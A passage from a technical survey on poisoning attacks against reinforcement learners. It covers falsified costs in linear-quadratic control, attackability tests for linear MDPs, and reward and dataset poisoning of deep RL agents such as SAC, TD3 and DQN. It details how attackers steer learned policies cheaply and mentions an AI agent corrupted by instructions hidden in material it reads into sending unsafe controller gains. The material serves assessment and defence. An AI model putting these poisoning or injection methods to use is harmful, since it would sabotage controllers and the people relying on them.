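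Discounting creates a second exception. Huang and Zhu's claim that false costs can't lead a learner to an unstable policy holds without discounting. It fails for the one-state system when the discount factor is below 1/1.2, or about 0.83, because a learner that discounts the future heavily may let the state grow in order to use less force now. With γ = 0.5 and a state weight one tenth of the action weight, the optimal gain is −0.14 and the state grows by almost 6% per step. An assessor should therefore check the discount factor before relying on Huang and Zhu's claim.

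### How far a small falsification moves the policy

In tabular reinforcement learning, even a tiny false reward can decide between two tied actions, but if the actions aren't tied, a small enough one doesn't change the choice. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (2019), which studies Q-learning, describes a region of costs within which an attacker can't produce the target policy.

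The linear-quadratic learner has neither ties nor a safe region. Almost any change in the weights moves its policy, but a small change moves it only a little. Huang and Zhu proved that for small falsifications

‖K† − K‖ ≤ c₁‖D† − D‖ + c₂‖E† − E‖

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the dynamics and the true costs. The offset has a similar bound with an extra term for d. The constants grow when the true controlled system is slow to settle and when the smallest action weight is low.

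The result, which they describe as an upper bound on the falsification an attacker needs, can be rearranged into a lower bound. To move the gain by a given amount, the attacker must change the weights by at least that amount divided by the larger constant. The lower bound is more useful to a defender, but the guarantee is weak. The formula for c₂ is valid only if every action weight is above 1, and the theorem also requires the change in E to be at most half the smallest action weight. Their experiment meets neither condition, since its action weights are 0.5 and the change in E is 0.419. Multiplying all the costs by a large enough constant removes the first problem without affecting the policy. When the costs of the one-state system are doubled, c₁ is about 12.4, or 150 times the true rate of change.

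For a system this small, an assessor can directly calculate how fast the gain changes with the cost weights. Cutting the state weight from 1 to 0.9 moves the gain from −0.794 to −0.776, and halving it moves the gain to −0.68. The gain is more sensitive near the edge of its possible range, which a bound calculated at the true costs doesn't account for. The same small absolute change in the ratio of the weights moves the gain nine times as far at K = −0.4 as at K = −0.79.

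Learners that search for a gain by trial and error have a similar property. Li, Kounatidis and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Derivative-free Methods for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study one that never estimates the dynamics. It tries a gain slightly to either side of the current one and moves towards whichever has the lower total cost. They prove that if the error in each update stays below a limit, the learner ends up close to the optimal gain with high probability. They had measurement noise and approximation errors in mind, but their proof depends only on the size of the errors, so it should also hold for errors that an attacker chooses.

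The limit applies to the update, not to the reported cost, and this kind of learner amplifies false costs. It multiplies the difference between the two costs by the number of entries in the gain and divides by 2r, where r is the distance between the current gain and each trial gain. For a gain with 18 entries and r = 0.01, a false difference of 0.001 becomes an error of 0.9 in the update. The permitted error and the permitted r both shrink with the square root of the cost gap that the designer will accept, so cutting that gap to a tenth also cuts the permitted false cost difference to about a tenth.

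### What the experiments changed

Huang and Zhu's attack on a batch learner, like Ma and colleagues', used 400 records from a simulated vehicle under random forces. Their vehicle moves in three dimensions and should come to rest at the origin, but the attacker wanted it to stop at (1, 0, −1), which Huang and Zhu call a dangerous position. The false costs differed from the true ones by 2.296% (2.2107 against 96.2731), compared with about 0.6% in Ma and colleagues' attack. The learner adopted offsets of 0.58, −0.04 and −0.53, which bring the vehicle to rest within about 0.03 of the target.

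These percentages come from attacks that changed the controller's offset and kept almost exactly the gain that the learner would have found anyway. Huang and Zhu's clean and poisoned batch learners have the same gain to all four printed decimals. Ma and colleagues derived their target by moving the goal in the cost function without changing the weights on state and force, which also guaranteed that the target was feasible. The experiments show that a small change to the data can move a stopping point, but they don't test how large a change is needed to make a controller sluggish or aggressive.

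Suppose the recorded states and forces in the one-state system are independent and normally distributed around zero, and the attacker finds the false costs of the allowed form that differ least from the true costs. The table gives the Euclidean size of the falsification as a share of the true costs. With a nonzero stopping point, the undiscounted total cost never converges, so the learner here minimises the average cost per step, which leads to the same formulas for K and k.

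| Attacker's aim | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the stopping point from 0 to 1, same gain | 51% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Change the gain from −0.79 to −0.4, same stopping point | 49% | 49% | 49% |

An attacker can move the stopping point by adding a term proportional to x, which is small next to the squared terms that dominate the cost when the data are widely scattered. Changing the gain requires altering the squared terms themselves, and wider scatter doesn't help. A percentage reported for an offset attack therefore means little unless the report also states how far the stopping point moved relative to the spread of the data.

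The vehicles offer the attacker another saving. With a discount factor of 0.9 and steps of a tenth of a second, a false reward equal to the position p has exactly the same effect on the offset as a false reward of 0.9 times the velocity v. The two differ by −p + 0.9v, which is a reward-shaping term with potential Φ = 10p and so can't affect the best policy. A vehicle under random forces can drift several units while moving slowly, so lying about velocity probably changes the recorded rewards much less than lying about position. Huang and Zhu's solution for the cost weights uses both. It puts false linear weights of 0.1448 on position and 0.1608 on velocity, a ratio of 0.9, which is the cheapest combination. (The paper misprints one of the velocity weights as −1.6084. Only −0.1608 agrees with the total that it reports.)

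Their other experiment misled an online learner. This learner starts with a controller, applies it with some added noise, and estimates that controller's Q-function from the costs. It then switches to the gain and offset that look best under the estimate, and repeats. The attacker knows the system, solves the convex problem once for the false weights, and then replaces each cost with the value those weights give. After 22 updates the learner had offsets of 0.52, 0.01 and −0.51, which put the stopping point about 0.1 from the target. The gains again stayed close to the clean ones.

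The weights behind these false signals changed a great deal, although the abstract describes the signals as staying close to the true ones. The change in D has a size of 1.088, or 44% of D's own size, and the change in E has a size of 0.419, or 48% of E's. The changes to D and E offset each other, which preserved the gain. When the vehicle stands still at (1, 0, −1), the true cost is 2 and the false cost is 0.58. This gap remains as the vehicle settles there, so anyone able to compute the true cost from the position would see it at every step.

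The batch and online figures also measure different things. The batch attacker minimised the change in 400 recorded numbers, and the online attacker minimised the change in the weights. Neither figure can be predicted from the other, so an assessor comparing two controllers has to use the same measure for both.

### Changing the dynamics or the gain instead

Work from 2025 and 2026 avoids the limits on false costs by attacking other parts of the design. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control*, Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2025) alter the dynamics, rather than the costs, while the learner collects data. In their main setting, the learner is an intruder seeking the most damaging input to a system, and the defender misleads the intruder into learning a milder one. They note that an attacker can use the same method against an ordinary learning controller, and that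 this problem is easier.

The deceiver knows the system and adds an input proportional to the state. The system then behaves like a different linear system, so it doesn't matter which algorithm the learner uses. The deceiver chooses the input by trading off the distance between the learned and target gains against the size of the deception. In simulations of an aircraft, the intruder learned attacks that did less damage.

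In the one-state system, this method produces the gain that separate costs on state and action can't. If the attacker adds 0.69x to the motion while the learner collects data, the data fit x′ = 1.89x + u. The best gain for that system is −1.5 under the true cost weights, which are equal. Once the attacker stops, the learner applies this gain to the real system and overshoots at every step. An attacker can also make the data fit the same false system without touching the machine, by falsifying the recorded states, as King and colleagues and Digge and colleagues do in different ways.

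An attacker may not need any training data. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *Stable but Unsafe*, describe control systems in which an AI agent sends new gains, cost weights or reference signals to the controller while it runs. An attacker could replace these values on their way to the controller, or corrupt the agent through its memory or instructions hidden in material it reads. Authenticating the messages stops the first attack but not the second, because in the second the agent itself produces the bad values.

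They analyse false gains and leave false cost weights to future work. The agent and the controller both check that each new gain stabilises the system, so the attacker can use only gains that pass. Such a gain can still be dangerous. Suppose a controlled system has two state variables, and at each step the first becomes half its old value plus ten times the second, while the second halves. Both eventually shrink to zero, but if they start at 0 and 1, the first jumps to 10 before it declines, and a vehicle could leave its lane in that time. Monitors that compare predicted and measured outputs don't react either, because the predictor receives the same commands as the machine.

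The results on inverse optimality also apply to an attacker who rewrites the cost weights in such a system. This attacker sets D and E exactly and doesn't need to falsify hundreds of records for a learner to fit. If the controller recomputes its gain from the new weights without discounting, every positive choice of weights yields a stabilising gain, so the stability check never detects the attack. In the one-state system, a single message that changes the state weight from 1 to 0.02 produces the sluggish controller with K = −0.4. A limit on how far the weights may move between updates would catch that message, but it would miss a series of small steps to the same value.

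## Testing which policies can be induced when values are approximated

False costs can't produce every gain in a linear-quadratic problem, because the cost has a fixed form. Similarly, when a learner computes Q-values by weighting a fixed list of features, an attacker can install a policy only if some choice of weights ranks the target actions first. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues developed a test of this condition for linear MDPs, which computes the largest margin an attacker can give the target policy without falsifying any reward the learner earns by following it.

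### Values built from features

In a linear MDP, a vector φ(s, a) of d numbers, called *features*, describes each state-action pair. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

The transition probabilities are also linear in the features. Every policy's Q-function is therefore a weighted sum of the same features, so the learner estimates d weights for each step of an episode instead of a value for every state-action pair. The features can be complicated functions of state and action, such as the outputs of a neural network.

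For example, suppose a task has one state and one step, and the action is to set a valve to closed, half-open or open. The features of the three positions are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the true rewards are 1, ½ and 0. The half-open features are the average of the other two, so the learner's value for half-open is always the average of its values for closed and open. An average can't exceed both of the numbers being averaged, so no false rewards, however large, can make half-open strictly best for this learner.

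If each position had its own feature, the attacker could cut the reward for closed to 0, and half-open would have the highest value by ½. This is the tabular case, in which each state-action pair has one feature that equals 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, so the weights are the entries of the table.

### The test

The attacker in the test is white-box, and the attack cost is the total absolute change in rewards over T episodes of H steps each. A task is *attackable* for a given target policy if, against every no-regret learner, some attack meets two conditions with high probability: the learner follows the target policy in all but a share of episodes that approaches zero as T grows, and the attack cost grows more slowly than T. For example, an attack cost of 50√T would meet the second condition, averaging 0.5 per episode over 10,000 episodes and 0.05 over a million.

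The program looks for false reward weights θ† for each step h of the episode:

maximise ε, subject to

1. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε, for every action a other than π†(s)
2. φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ
3. ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d

Q† is the Q-function under the false rewards. The first constraint makes the target action best by at least ε. The second keeps the rewards for target actions true, so the attacker does not alter any rewards while the learner follows the target policy. Both apply only in states that the target policy visits at that step. The third keeps the false rewards bounded. If the learner is assumed to follow the target policy after its current action, Q† is linear in the unknown weights. Only the third constraint is then quadratic, and the program is convex. By the theorem, the task is attackable exactly when the largest possible margin, ε\*, is positive.

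A two-state, two-step counterexample by Rangi and colleagues shows that the result depends heavily on details of the constraints. In the counterexample, the target policy is to always stay, which earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, while moving earns 1.

| Where episodes start | Limit on false rewards | Largest margin ε\* |
|---|---|---|
| Either state | Between 0 and 1 | −0.1 |
| First state only | Between 0 and 1 | 0.25 |
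| Either state | Constraint 3 only | About 1.7 |

The first row is the value that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report. In the second row, the target policy never visits the second state, so the attacker can falsify the 0.6 there. In the third row, the weight vector can have a length of up to 2, which allows negative rewards for moving. The reported −0.1 therefore holds only if rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The paper's definition of a linear MDP includes this limit, but constraint 3 doesn't enforce it. An assessor should add the range check that the real learner applies.

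The second row also shows a gap in the first constraint. The paper's appendix computes Q† as if the learner returned to the target policy after one deviation. If the attacker leaves the reward for moving out of the second state at 1, the program still gives a margin of 0.25, but a learner that moves twice earns 1 instead of 0.5. The attacker therefore has to cut that reward too, which is easy in the tabular case but may be impossible when states share features. The margin should therefore also hold in every state a deviation can reach.

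Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also derive Δ₃, the threshold above which Zhang and colleagues' 2020 tabular attack is sure to succeed. For an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ, they give the margin as 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ). This formula can't be exact. In the earlier task where staying earns 1 and moving earns 0, Δ₃ is 0.95, so the formula gives a margin of +0.02 for Δ = 0.97. But constraint 2 fixes the reward for moving at 0, and the attacker can cut the reward for staying only to 0.03, so the margin is −0.03. Zhang and colleagues' attacker can also raise the reward for moving.

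### Why the sign of the margin decides

Suppose ε\* is positive. The attacker reports the reward given by θ† only when the learner deviates or enters a state that the target policy never visits. Because of constraint 2, the learner sees a single consistent task in which the target policy is best. Every episode with a deviation costs the learner at least ε\*, so

episodes with a deviation ≤ regret / ε\*

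Each of these episodes costs the attacker a bounded amount, so the attack cost, like the regret, grows more slowly than T.

For the other direction, suppose that ε\* is negative but an attack succeeds with little poisoning. The proof derives a contradiction using one learner, LSVI-UCB. This learner fits its weights by least squares, adds a bonus to the value of actions whose estimates are uncertain, and picks the action with the highest total.

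If the attack works, the learner takes the target actions in nearly every episode. The attack changes the rewards by only a small total amount, so the false part of the rewards the learner receives for these actions is negligible on average, and its estimates for them approach the true ones. Each time it picks a target action, that action's estimated value plus bonus must be at least as high as every other action's, and the bonuses on the target actions shrink towards zero. In the limit, the learner's weights therefore yield false rewards that satisfy the program with a margin of zero or more, which contradicts a negative ε\*.

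A margin of exactly zero, as with the half-open valve, needs a separate argument. The paper's argument for this case covers only attackers who use fixed false rewards of the kind the program describes.

### What intrinsic robustness protects against

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a task *intrinsically robust* for a target policy if it isn't attackable. This robustness comes from how the rewards, transitions and features fit together, but it doesn't necessarily protect every learner. A task is attackable only if *every* no-regret learner can be attacked with little tampering, so one learner that can't be is enough to make the task robust, and others may still be easy to attack.

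A simple example is a learner that explores for the first T^(2/3) episodes and then always uses the best policy it found. Such a learner can have low regret on clean data. In Rangi and colleagues' task, an attacker can, during exploration, cut the reward of 0.6 to 0.2 and give moving a reward of 0, and then stop the attack. The learner always chooses to stay from then on, and the attack cost grows only as T^(2/3), although the task has a margin of −0.1. A controller that is trained once and then deployed resembles this learner more than it resembles LSVI-UCB, which keeps updating on new data.

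A finding of intrinsic robustness also doesn't show whether an attacker with a large budget would fail. An assessor can check how much this robustness depends on the budget by removing constraint 2 and solving again. In Rangi and colleagues' task, the margin becomes positive, so an attacker with a large enough budget can succeed. For the half-open valve, the margin stays at zero because the features prevent the attack whatever the budget.

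An attacker who controls a fixed share of a dataset, like the warehouse contractor who can edit 1% of the records, has a budget that grows in proportion to the data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that no offline learner can be fully robust to such an attacker in every linear MDP. In the worst case, the learned policy falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to the number of features times the corrupted share, even if the attacker changes only rewards.

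### A throttle with continuous settings

Suppose a task has one state and one step, the action is a throttle setting a from −1 to 1, and the true reward is 0.5 − 0.3a. With the features 1 and a (scaled down, since the theory requires feature vectors no longer than 1), every value function is a straight line in a. Unless it is flat, a line peaks at one end of the interval, so the attacker can teach the learner to use full throttle or full reverse, but no setting in between. With a² as a third feature, value functions can be parabolas, and the attacker can place the peak at any setting.

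Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say their result carries over to continuous states and actions. They replace the probability of visiting a state with a probability density and write that the core analysis "remains fundamentally unchanged". That claim is too optimistic for both halves of the theorem.

Constraint 1 requires a fixed margin over every other action, which is impossible when the features, and therefore the Q-values, vary continuously with the action. With a single target action, ε\* can never be positive, so every such task would count as robust under the theorem. That would be wrong in practice, because an attacker can bring the learner arbitrarily close to a target setting of 0.3.

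The proof for negative margins requires a finite number of states. It uses the smallest probability with which the target policy visits any state on its path, and in a continuous space a single state usually has probability zero. It also changes LSVI-UCB's usual settings so that the learner shrinks its weights more strongly as the number of states grows, which is undefined when there are infinitely many. The argument about averaged features applies to any number of states, because a learner that uses those features won't prefer the target action if no weights rank it first.

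### Target sets in the program

The paper's extension to target action sets solves the problem with the margin. If the attacker accepts any setting within 0.1 of the target and false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the throttle gives these results:

| Target | Steepest false reward | Margin over settings outside the set | Bound on unwanted choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full throttle, a = 1 | 0.2 − 0.1(1 − a) | 0.01 | 100 × regret |
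| Interior setting, a = 0.3 | 0.41 − 0.243(a − 0.3)² | 0.0024 | 412 × regret |

Halving the radius quadruples the bound for the interior setting but only doubles it for full throttle, so extreme commands are easier to induce than moderate ones in this example.

The attack cost also differs from the tabular case, where it is zero whenever the learner takes the target action. A learner with continuous actions is almost always slightly off the target, so the attacker has to falsify the reward a little each time. In the interior example, being off by a small distance x adds 0.243x² to the learner's regret and about 0.3x to the attack cost. If the regret grows as √T, the attack cost can grow as fast as T^(3/4). This is still slower than T, so the attack remains cheap under the definition.

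The extended program must also require the chosen action to be at least as good as the other accepted actions. Without this constraint, the chosen action only has to beat the actions outside the set, and the program can give a false positive. Suppose the attacker of the valve accepts half-open or open. With false rewards of 0 for closed, ½ for half-open and 1 for open, the half-open position keeps its true reward and beats closed by ½, so the program returns a margin of ½. But the learner will choose open, and the attacker must then report a reward of 1 instead of 0 at every step, so the total corruption is proportional to T.

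Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also assume that all policies in the target set can visit the same states, and they give a counterexample to show why this is needed. Without this assumption, the false rewards may lead the learner to choose an accepted action that takes it to a state where the attack doesn't work. Policies that visit different sets of states need separate tests. In a machine with deterministic motion, a slightly different force leads to a slightly different next state, so even two nearly identical policies may violate the assumption. The assumption would hold if random disturbances could push the machine to any state.

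### Tests on simulated machines

The experiments use three continuous control tasks: making a two-legged robot run (HalfCheetah), rocking a car back and forth to climb a hill (MountainCar), and swinging a rod upright (Pendulum). None is a linear MDP in its raw state and action variables, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, a method that learns features under which the rewards and transitions are approximately linear.

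CTRL gives different features each time it runs. It was rerun, sometimes with early stopping and hand-tuned settings, until each task had 100 representations that the program classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust. The white-box attack then ran on each representation for up to 20,000 episodes. The target policies came from learners trained on versions of the tasks with a changed reward.

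| Task | Target behaviour | Sign that the attack succeeded | Success when predicted vulnerable | Failure when predicted robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Run backwards | Average speed is negative | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | Average position is on that hill's side of the start | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the rod at 90 degrees | Average angle is within 5 degrees of 90 | 97% | 93% |

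They also fitted a straight line to the attacker's total amount of poisoning over the first 500 steps and tested whether the later total stayed below it. It stayed below the line in every case predicted to be vulnerable, but failed to in 92% to 95% of cases predicted to be robust. On FrozenLake, a discrete grid task, the predictions about behaviour were correct for 98% and 93% of those two groups, so the predictions were about as accurate on continuous tasks as in the tabular setting.

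Judged by behaviour, a verdict of "robust" was thus wrong in 7% to 12% of cases. The criteria for success are also much looser than the theorem's, which requires the learner to take the target action in every state it reaches. A robot that runs backwards in any manner counts as a success, and so could a car that only rocks in the valley, if its average position is slightly to one side by chance. The Pendulum measure is the strictest of the three.

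The most important limitation is that the vulnerable and robust groups contain the same machines. HalfCheetah was vulnerable under some learned features and robust under others, although its true reward and the attacker's goal never changed. The experiments therefore show that the program predicts what happens with a given set of features, but not that one machine is harder to attack than another. The learned features also become more alike as CTRL converges, so some of the robust sets may be a result of unfinished training.

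Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues hypothesize that attackability carries over approximately from the learned representation to the original task. The theorem gives no guarantee for nonlinear environments. In their conclusion, they nevertheless call intrinsic robustness "a strong safeguard" for applied systems. An operator could rely on this safeguard only if the task were found to be robust under many separately trained representations, including the features that the deployed learner uses.

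### Sampled actions and noisy features

To solve the program for these machines, the researchers had to replace infinitely many competing actions with a finite sample. They mention sampled constraints but don't explain, in the paper or its appendix, how they chose the actions. That choice can change whether the program classifies a task as vulnerable. For the throttle with a single target of 0.3, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.0024, and a spacing of 0.01 gives 0.000024. Both margins are positive, so the program classifies the task as vulnerable, even though the margin over the full range is zero. An assessor can avoid this problem by using a target set with a stated radius and then refining the grid until the margin stops changing.

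A separate experiment tested how errors in the inputs affect the verdict. It added Gaussian noise to the reward weights of random linear MDPs with 20 states, 5 actions, 10 features and 10 steps per episode. When the margin was above 0.1 or below −0.1, the noise almost never changed its sign, and 98% to 100% of the verdicts were correct even at the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 0.2. When the margin was between −0.1 and 0.1, accuracy fell to 73% at a noise level of 0.1 and to 60% at 0.2. Both of the throttle's margins are well inside this less reliable range.

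Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the sign. Even low levels of noise in the features often changed it, though the paper gives no figures. This is a concern in robotics because CTRL has to estimate the features.

### An attacker who doesn't know the task

The black-box version of the attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker falsifies rewards for all actions, including the target ones, to steer the learner to the target policy. The attacker can do this without a full model of the transitions, by using regression on the states that follow to estimate how each action affects one chosen measure of future value. In the second stage, once the estimated margin is large enough, the attacker holds the false rewards constant and lets the learner settle.

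The attacker sees each true reward before replacing it, so these episodes also reveal how well the target policy really performs. In the second stage, the attacker uses this information to design a penalty for every other action, large enough to cover the remaining uncertainty. Target actions now earn their true reward, plus small corrections for the false rewards of the first stage. If the first stage takes about √T episodes, the total cost is at most of the order

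d^(3/2) · H^(5/2) · S · T^(3/4)

where S is the number of states. This grows more slowly than T, but the other factors are large. For the random tasks with 20 states, they come to 200,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, falsifying every reward completely would cost at most 10 per episode, so the bound says nothing useful until T exceeds about 10¹⁷, even if the hidden constants are 1. With infinitely many states it says nothing at all.

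The guarantee also needs strong assumptions. The attacker must know the features and have a set of states that the learner never leaves, whatever action it takes. The learner must use a particular kind of model-based method that acts on optimistic estimates, and its data must cover all the relevant features. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that the learner's regret stays under control after the switch to the second stage and that suitable corrections exist.

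The experiments use a simpler attack, which makes small changes to the rewards for 5,000 steps, estimates the program's inputs, and then falsifies the reward whenever the learner departs from the target policy. Its success would not confirm the theorem's bound, and its failure would not show that the learner is safe from poisoning. The published algorithm returns "non-attackable" when either stage fails to reach a positive margin, but as Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues point out, this means only that their construction failed on the available data. Another attack, or the same one with a different set of states, might still work.

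## Measuring reward and dataset poisoning on deep reinforcement learners

The test for linear MDPs uses a fixed list of features. A deep reinforcement learner keeps changing its features while it trains, so a result based on one list may not hold for it. There is also no formula for its final policy. Ma and colleagues could write the tabular learner's solution as linear constraints in the attacker's problem. For a neural network, the attacker would have to include a long series of small updates, each of which depends on random initial weights and randomly drawn records.

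An online learner's exploration affects which data it collects next, so one false reward can alter every later record. Researchers therefore design attacks with simple rules or approximations, train a learner on the poisoned data and measure the effect.

### Penalising arbitrary actions

Xu and colleagues (2022) studied an online attacker that sees each state, action and reward, and can add a number to the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker knows the range of possible states and actions, but not the dynamics, the reward function or the learning algorithm, and it doesn't store past observations. It aims to make the best policy found during training as bad as possible.

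Both of their main attacks start from an arbitrary policy, which the attacker can generate at random:

- **Action evasion** subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the learner's action is within a radius r of the arbitrary policy's action. The learner comes to avoid those actions. In a maze, the forbidden direction is likely to be the only way out at some junction.
- **Action inducing** subtracts the penalty whenever the learner's action is further than r from the arbitrary policy's action. The learner ends up imitating a policy that usually performs badly.

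The attacker only has to compare two actions, which requires no knowledge of the task. Both attacks need fewer changes as training goes on, because a learner that has adapted to the penalties rarely triggers them.

The guarantee for this saving is much weaker with continuous actions. With discrete actions, the share of steps that are falsified is at most about the share in which the learner departs from the best action in the falsified task. With continuous actions, the bound is the learner's average distance from that best action, divided by the smallest gap between that action and the edge of the penalised region. If the best action in the original task is inside the region, the best unpenalised action will normally be right at the edge, which makes the gap zero and the bound infinite.

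Xu and colleagues limited the size of each reward change, the number of falsified steps and the total change per episode. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, a single change could be as large as 25, although even a good policy earns at most about 4 per step. Across their eight tasks, the limit on a single change was three to seven times the range of the average reward per step. They write that the total change per episode stays below the difference in total reward between the best and worst possible episodes. This holds for their four continuous tasks but not for all the discrete ones. In MountainCar, the limit is 200 and the difference is 100.

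The table gives the reward of the best policy each learner found on Hopper, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, both learners reach about 3,500. SAC (soft actor-critic) adds a reward for keeping the policy's actions varied. The random-time attack changes the reward by a fixed amount at randomly chosen steps.

| Falsified steps | SAC: random times | SAC: evasion | SAC: inducing | TD3: random times | TD3: evasion | TD3: inducing |
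|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,468 | 3,463 | 3,397 | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,489 | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| 1% | 3,355 | 2,220 | 2,224 | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 3,492 | 55 | 2,901 | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |

With a 2% budget, the evasion attack destroyed both policies. The false rewards averaged at most 0.5 per step, a seventh of what the clean policy earns. The inducing attack, however, did less damage at 2% than at 1%. Results also varied widely between runs. For SAC under evasion at 1%, Xu and colleagues report a "variance" of 1,134, which is probably a standard deviation, so some runs may have collapsed while others were barely affected.

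Hopper's action consists of three motor commands between −1 and 1, so no action is more than 1.73 from the centre of the action space. The evasion attack used a radius of 2, so wherever the arbitrary policy picks an action near the centre, the attack penalises every possible action. The learner can then avoid further penalties only by falling over, which ends the episode. This may be why the rewards of 55 and 23 are so low.

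For discrete actions, Xu and colleagues attacked two versions of the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates a Q-value for each action. On four classic control tasks, CartPole, LunarLander, MountainCar and Acrobot, their attacks usually did more damage than the random-time attack. They failed in a few cases, such as one DQN version on LunarLander. Evasion is more drastic when there are few actions. CartPole has only two, so forbidding one in each state dictates the entire policy.

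The most detailed numbers for PPO come from Swimmer, a continuous task. Evasion cut the average reward during training from 30.1 to 14.8, and to −2.2 when the attacker forbade the actions of an expert policy. An older attack by Sun and colleagues, which requires knowing the learning algorithm, cut the reward only to 25.5. These tests used the older attack's rules, which allowed changes of about 1 per step in a task where the reward averages at most 0.12. The unpoisoned learner was also weak, since a good policy can earn 120.

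### Steering a learner to a chosen policy

Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the same kind of attacker a target policy. Their attack subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance from the target action:

false reward = true reward − Δ · |a − π†(s)| / L

L is the largest distance between any two actions, so the penalty never exceeds Δ. For discrete actions, the distance is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other, so the penalty is a fixed amount.

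With continuous actions, this formula works without a margin. The penalty has a sharp point at the target, so if it is steep enough to outweigh the true rewards, the target is exactly the best action. Suppose the Q-value then falls by at least 2 per unit of distance from the target. An action whose Q-value is within 0.01 of the maximum must be within 0.005 of the target, whereas a smooth peak with curvature 2 only guarantees that it is within 0.1. A neural network will round off the point to some extent.

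The table gives the average distance between the learner's actions and the target actions throughout training, including exploration. The last column compares the average change in reward per step with the per-step difference between the best and worst episodes, using Xu and colleagues' 2022 figures.

| Task and learner | Actions | Target policy | Distance without attack | Distance under attack | Average change, relative to reward range |
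|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, DQN | Discrete | Random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 13% |
| Acrobot, DQN | Discrete | Expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 56% |
| CartPole, DQN | Discrete | Random | 0.53 | 0.11 | 55% |
| CartPole, DQN | Discrete | Expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 120% |
| Hopper, DDPG | Continuous | Random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Hopper, DDPG | Continuous | Expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 105% |
| Walker2d, SAC | Continuous | Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 60% |
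| Walker2d, SAC | Continuous | Expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 180% |

The distances mean different things in the two halves of the table. For Acrobot, a distance of 0.09 means the learner took the wrong action 9% of the time. For Walker2d, a two-legged robot with six motors, a distance of 0.30 corresponds to an error of 0.6 in every motor command, if the error is spread evenly. That is three times the tolerance of 0.2 in Rathbun and colleagues' backdoor tests.

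Xu and Singh describe the attack's budget as limited, but for the expert target on Walker2d, the average false change was nearly twice the reward range, which an operator would see by plotting the rewards. Random targets took less effort than expert ones in every task. They are also the only targets available to an attacker who has never had access to the environment, because Xu and Singh trained their better target policies in it.

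On HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, they compared their attack with a fixed penalty for any action outside a ball around the target. The fixed penalty required more falsification and left the learner further from the target. However, they chose a ball with "the same or twice the radius of the action space". Taken literally, that would leave few actions to penalise, so a smaller ball might have done better.

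### Small changes to a stored dataset

An attacker who poisons a stored dataset has time to choose which records to change. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues target behaviour that is rare in the data. If a dataset mostly shows a car driving straight, an attacker can easily erase the few turns, and the learner has no other examples of turning to learn from.

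Continuous records never repeat exactly, so the attacker first sorts the state-action pairs into eight clusters of similar behaviour. The attacker then writes each sequence of five steps as a string of cluster labels and merges repeated labels, so that 3-3-3-5-5 becomes 3-5. Finally, the attacker finds the rarest strings and turns them into common ones by slightly altering the states and actions behind them, without changing any rewards.

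The limit of 0.05 on each change is a proportion, so each number in a state may change by up to 5% of the largest number in that state. If the largest number is a joint speed of 10, a joint angle of 0.1 may change by 0.5, which is five times its own value.

Altering 1% of the records cut the reward of conservative Q-learning (CQL), which gives low Q-values to actions absent from the data, from 3,132 to 438 on Walker2D. Reward fell by an average of 83% across four offline learners, three simulated robots and a driving simulator. The average drop was smallest in the driving task, at 68%. Altering 5% of the records instead of 1% lowered CQL's reward only slightly further, to 322. An attacker who could see only one stretch of the data, 1% of the total, still lowered it to 952. The reward was 689 with six clusters and 626 with ten.

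Small changes to 1% of the records cut behaviour cloning's reward on Walker2D from 744 to 107. This is hard to explain, because behaviour cloning fits a function to the recorded actions, and so few small changes should barely affect the fit. Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to the missing rare behaviour, but deleting the rare sequences did less harm than altering them. They suggest that the alterations also distort the common patterns. An assessor should reproduce this result before relying on it.

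Other attackers choose records by how strongly they influence training. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the total change to a dataset fixed and puts most of it into records where the learner's Q-value is far from its training target, r + γV(s′). *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends reward poisoning to stored datasets when the attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm.

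### Damage that appears during fine-tuning

A developer who tests a policy after offline training would notice a loss of 83%. *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL* (Yu, Kang and Zhang, 2024) describes an attack that this test would miss, since the damage occurs when the learner starts to fine-tune online. The victim trains with CQL on the stored data and then switches to SAC, which doesn't keep the Q-values of untried actions low.

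The attack inflates all Q-values by similar amounts. Suppose a robot's usual action has a value of 8, and CQL gives an untried action a value of 0. If the false rewards add 9 to both, the values become 17 and 9, and the robot behaves as before. During fine-tuning on true rewards, the value of the usual action soon returns to 8. The untried action still has a value of 9, so the robot tries it, even if it is a bad action.

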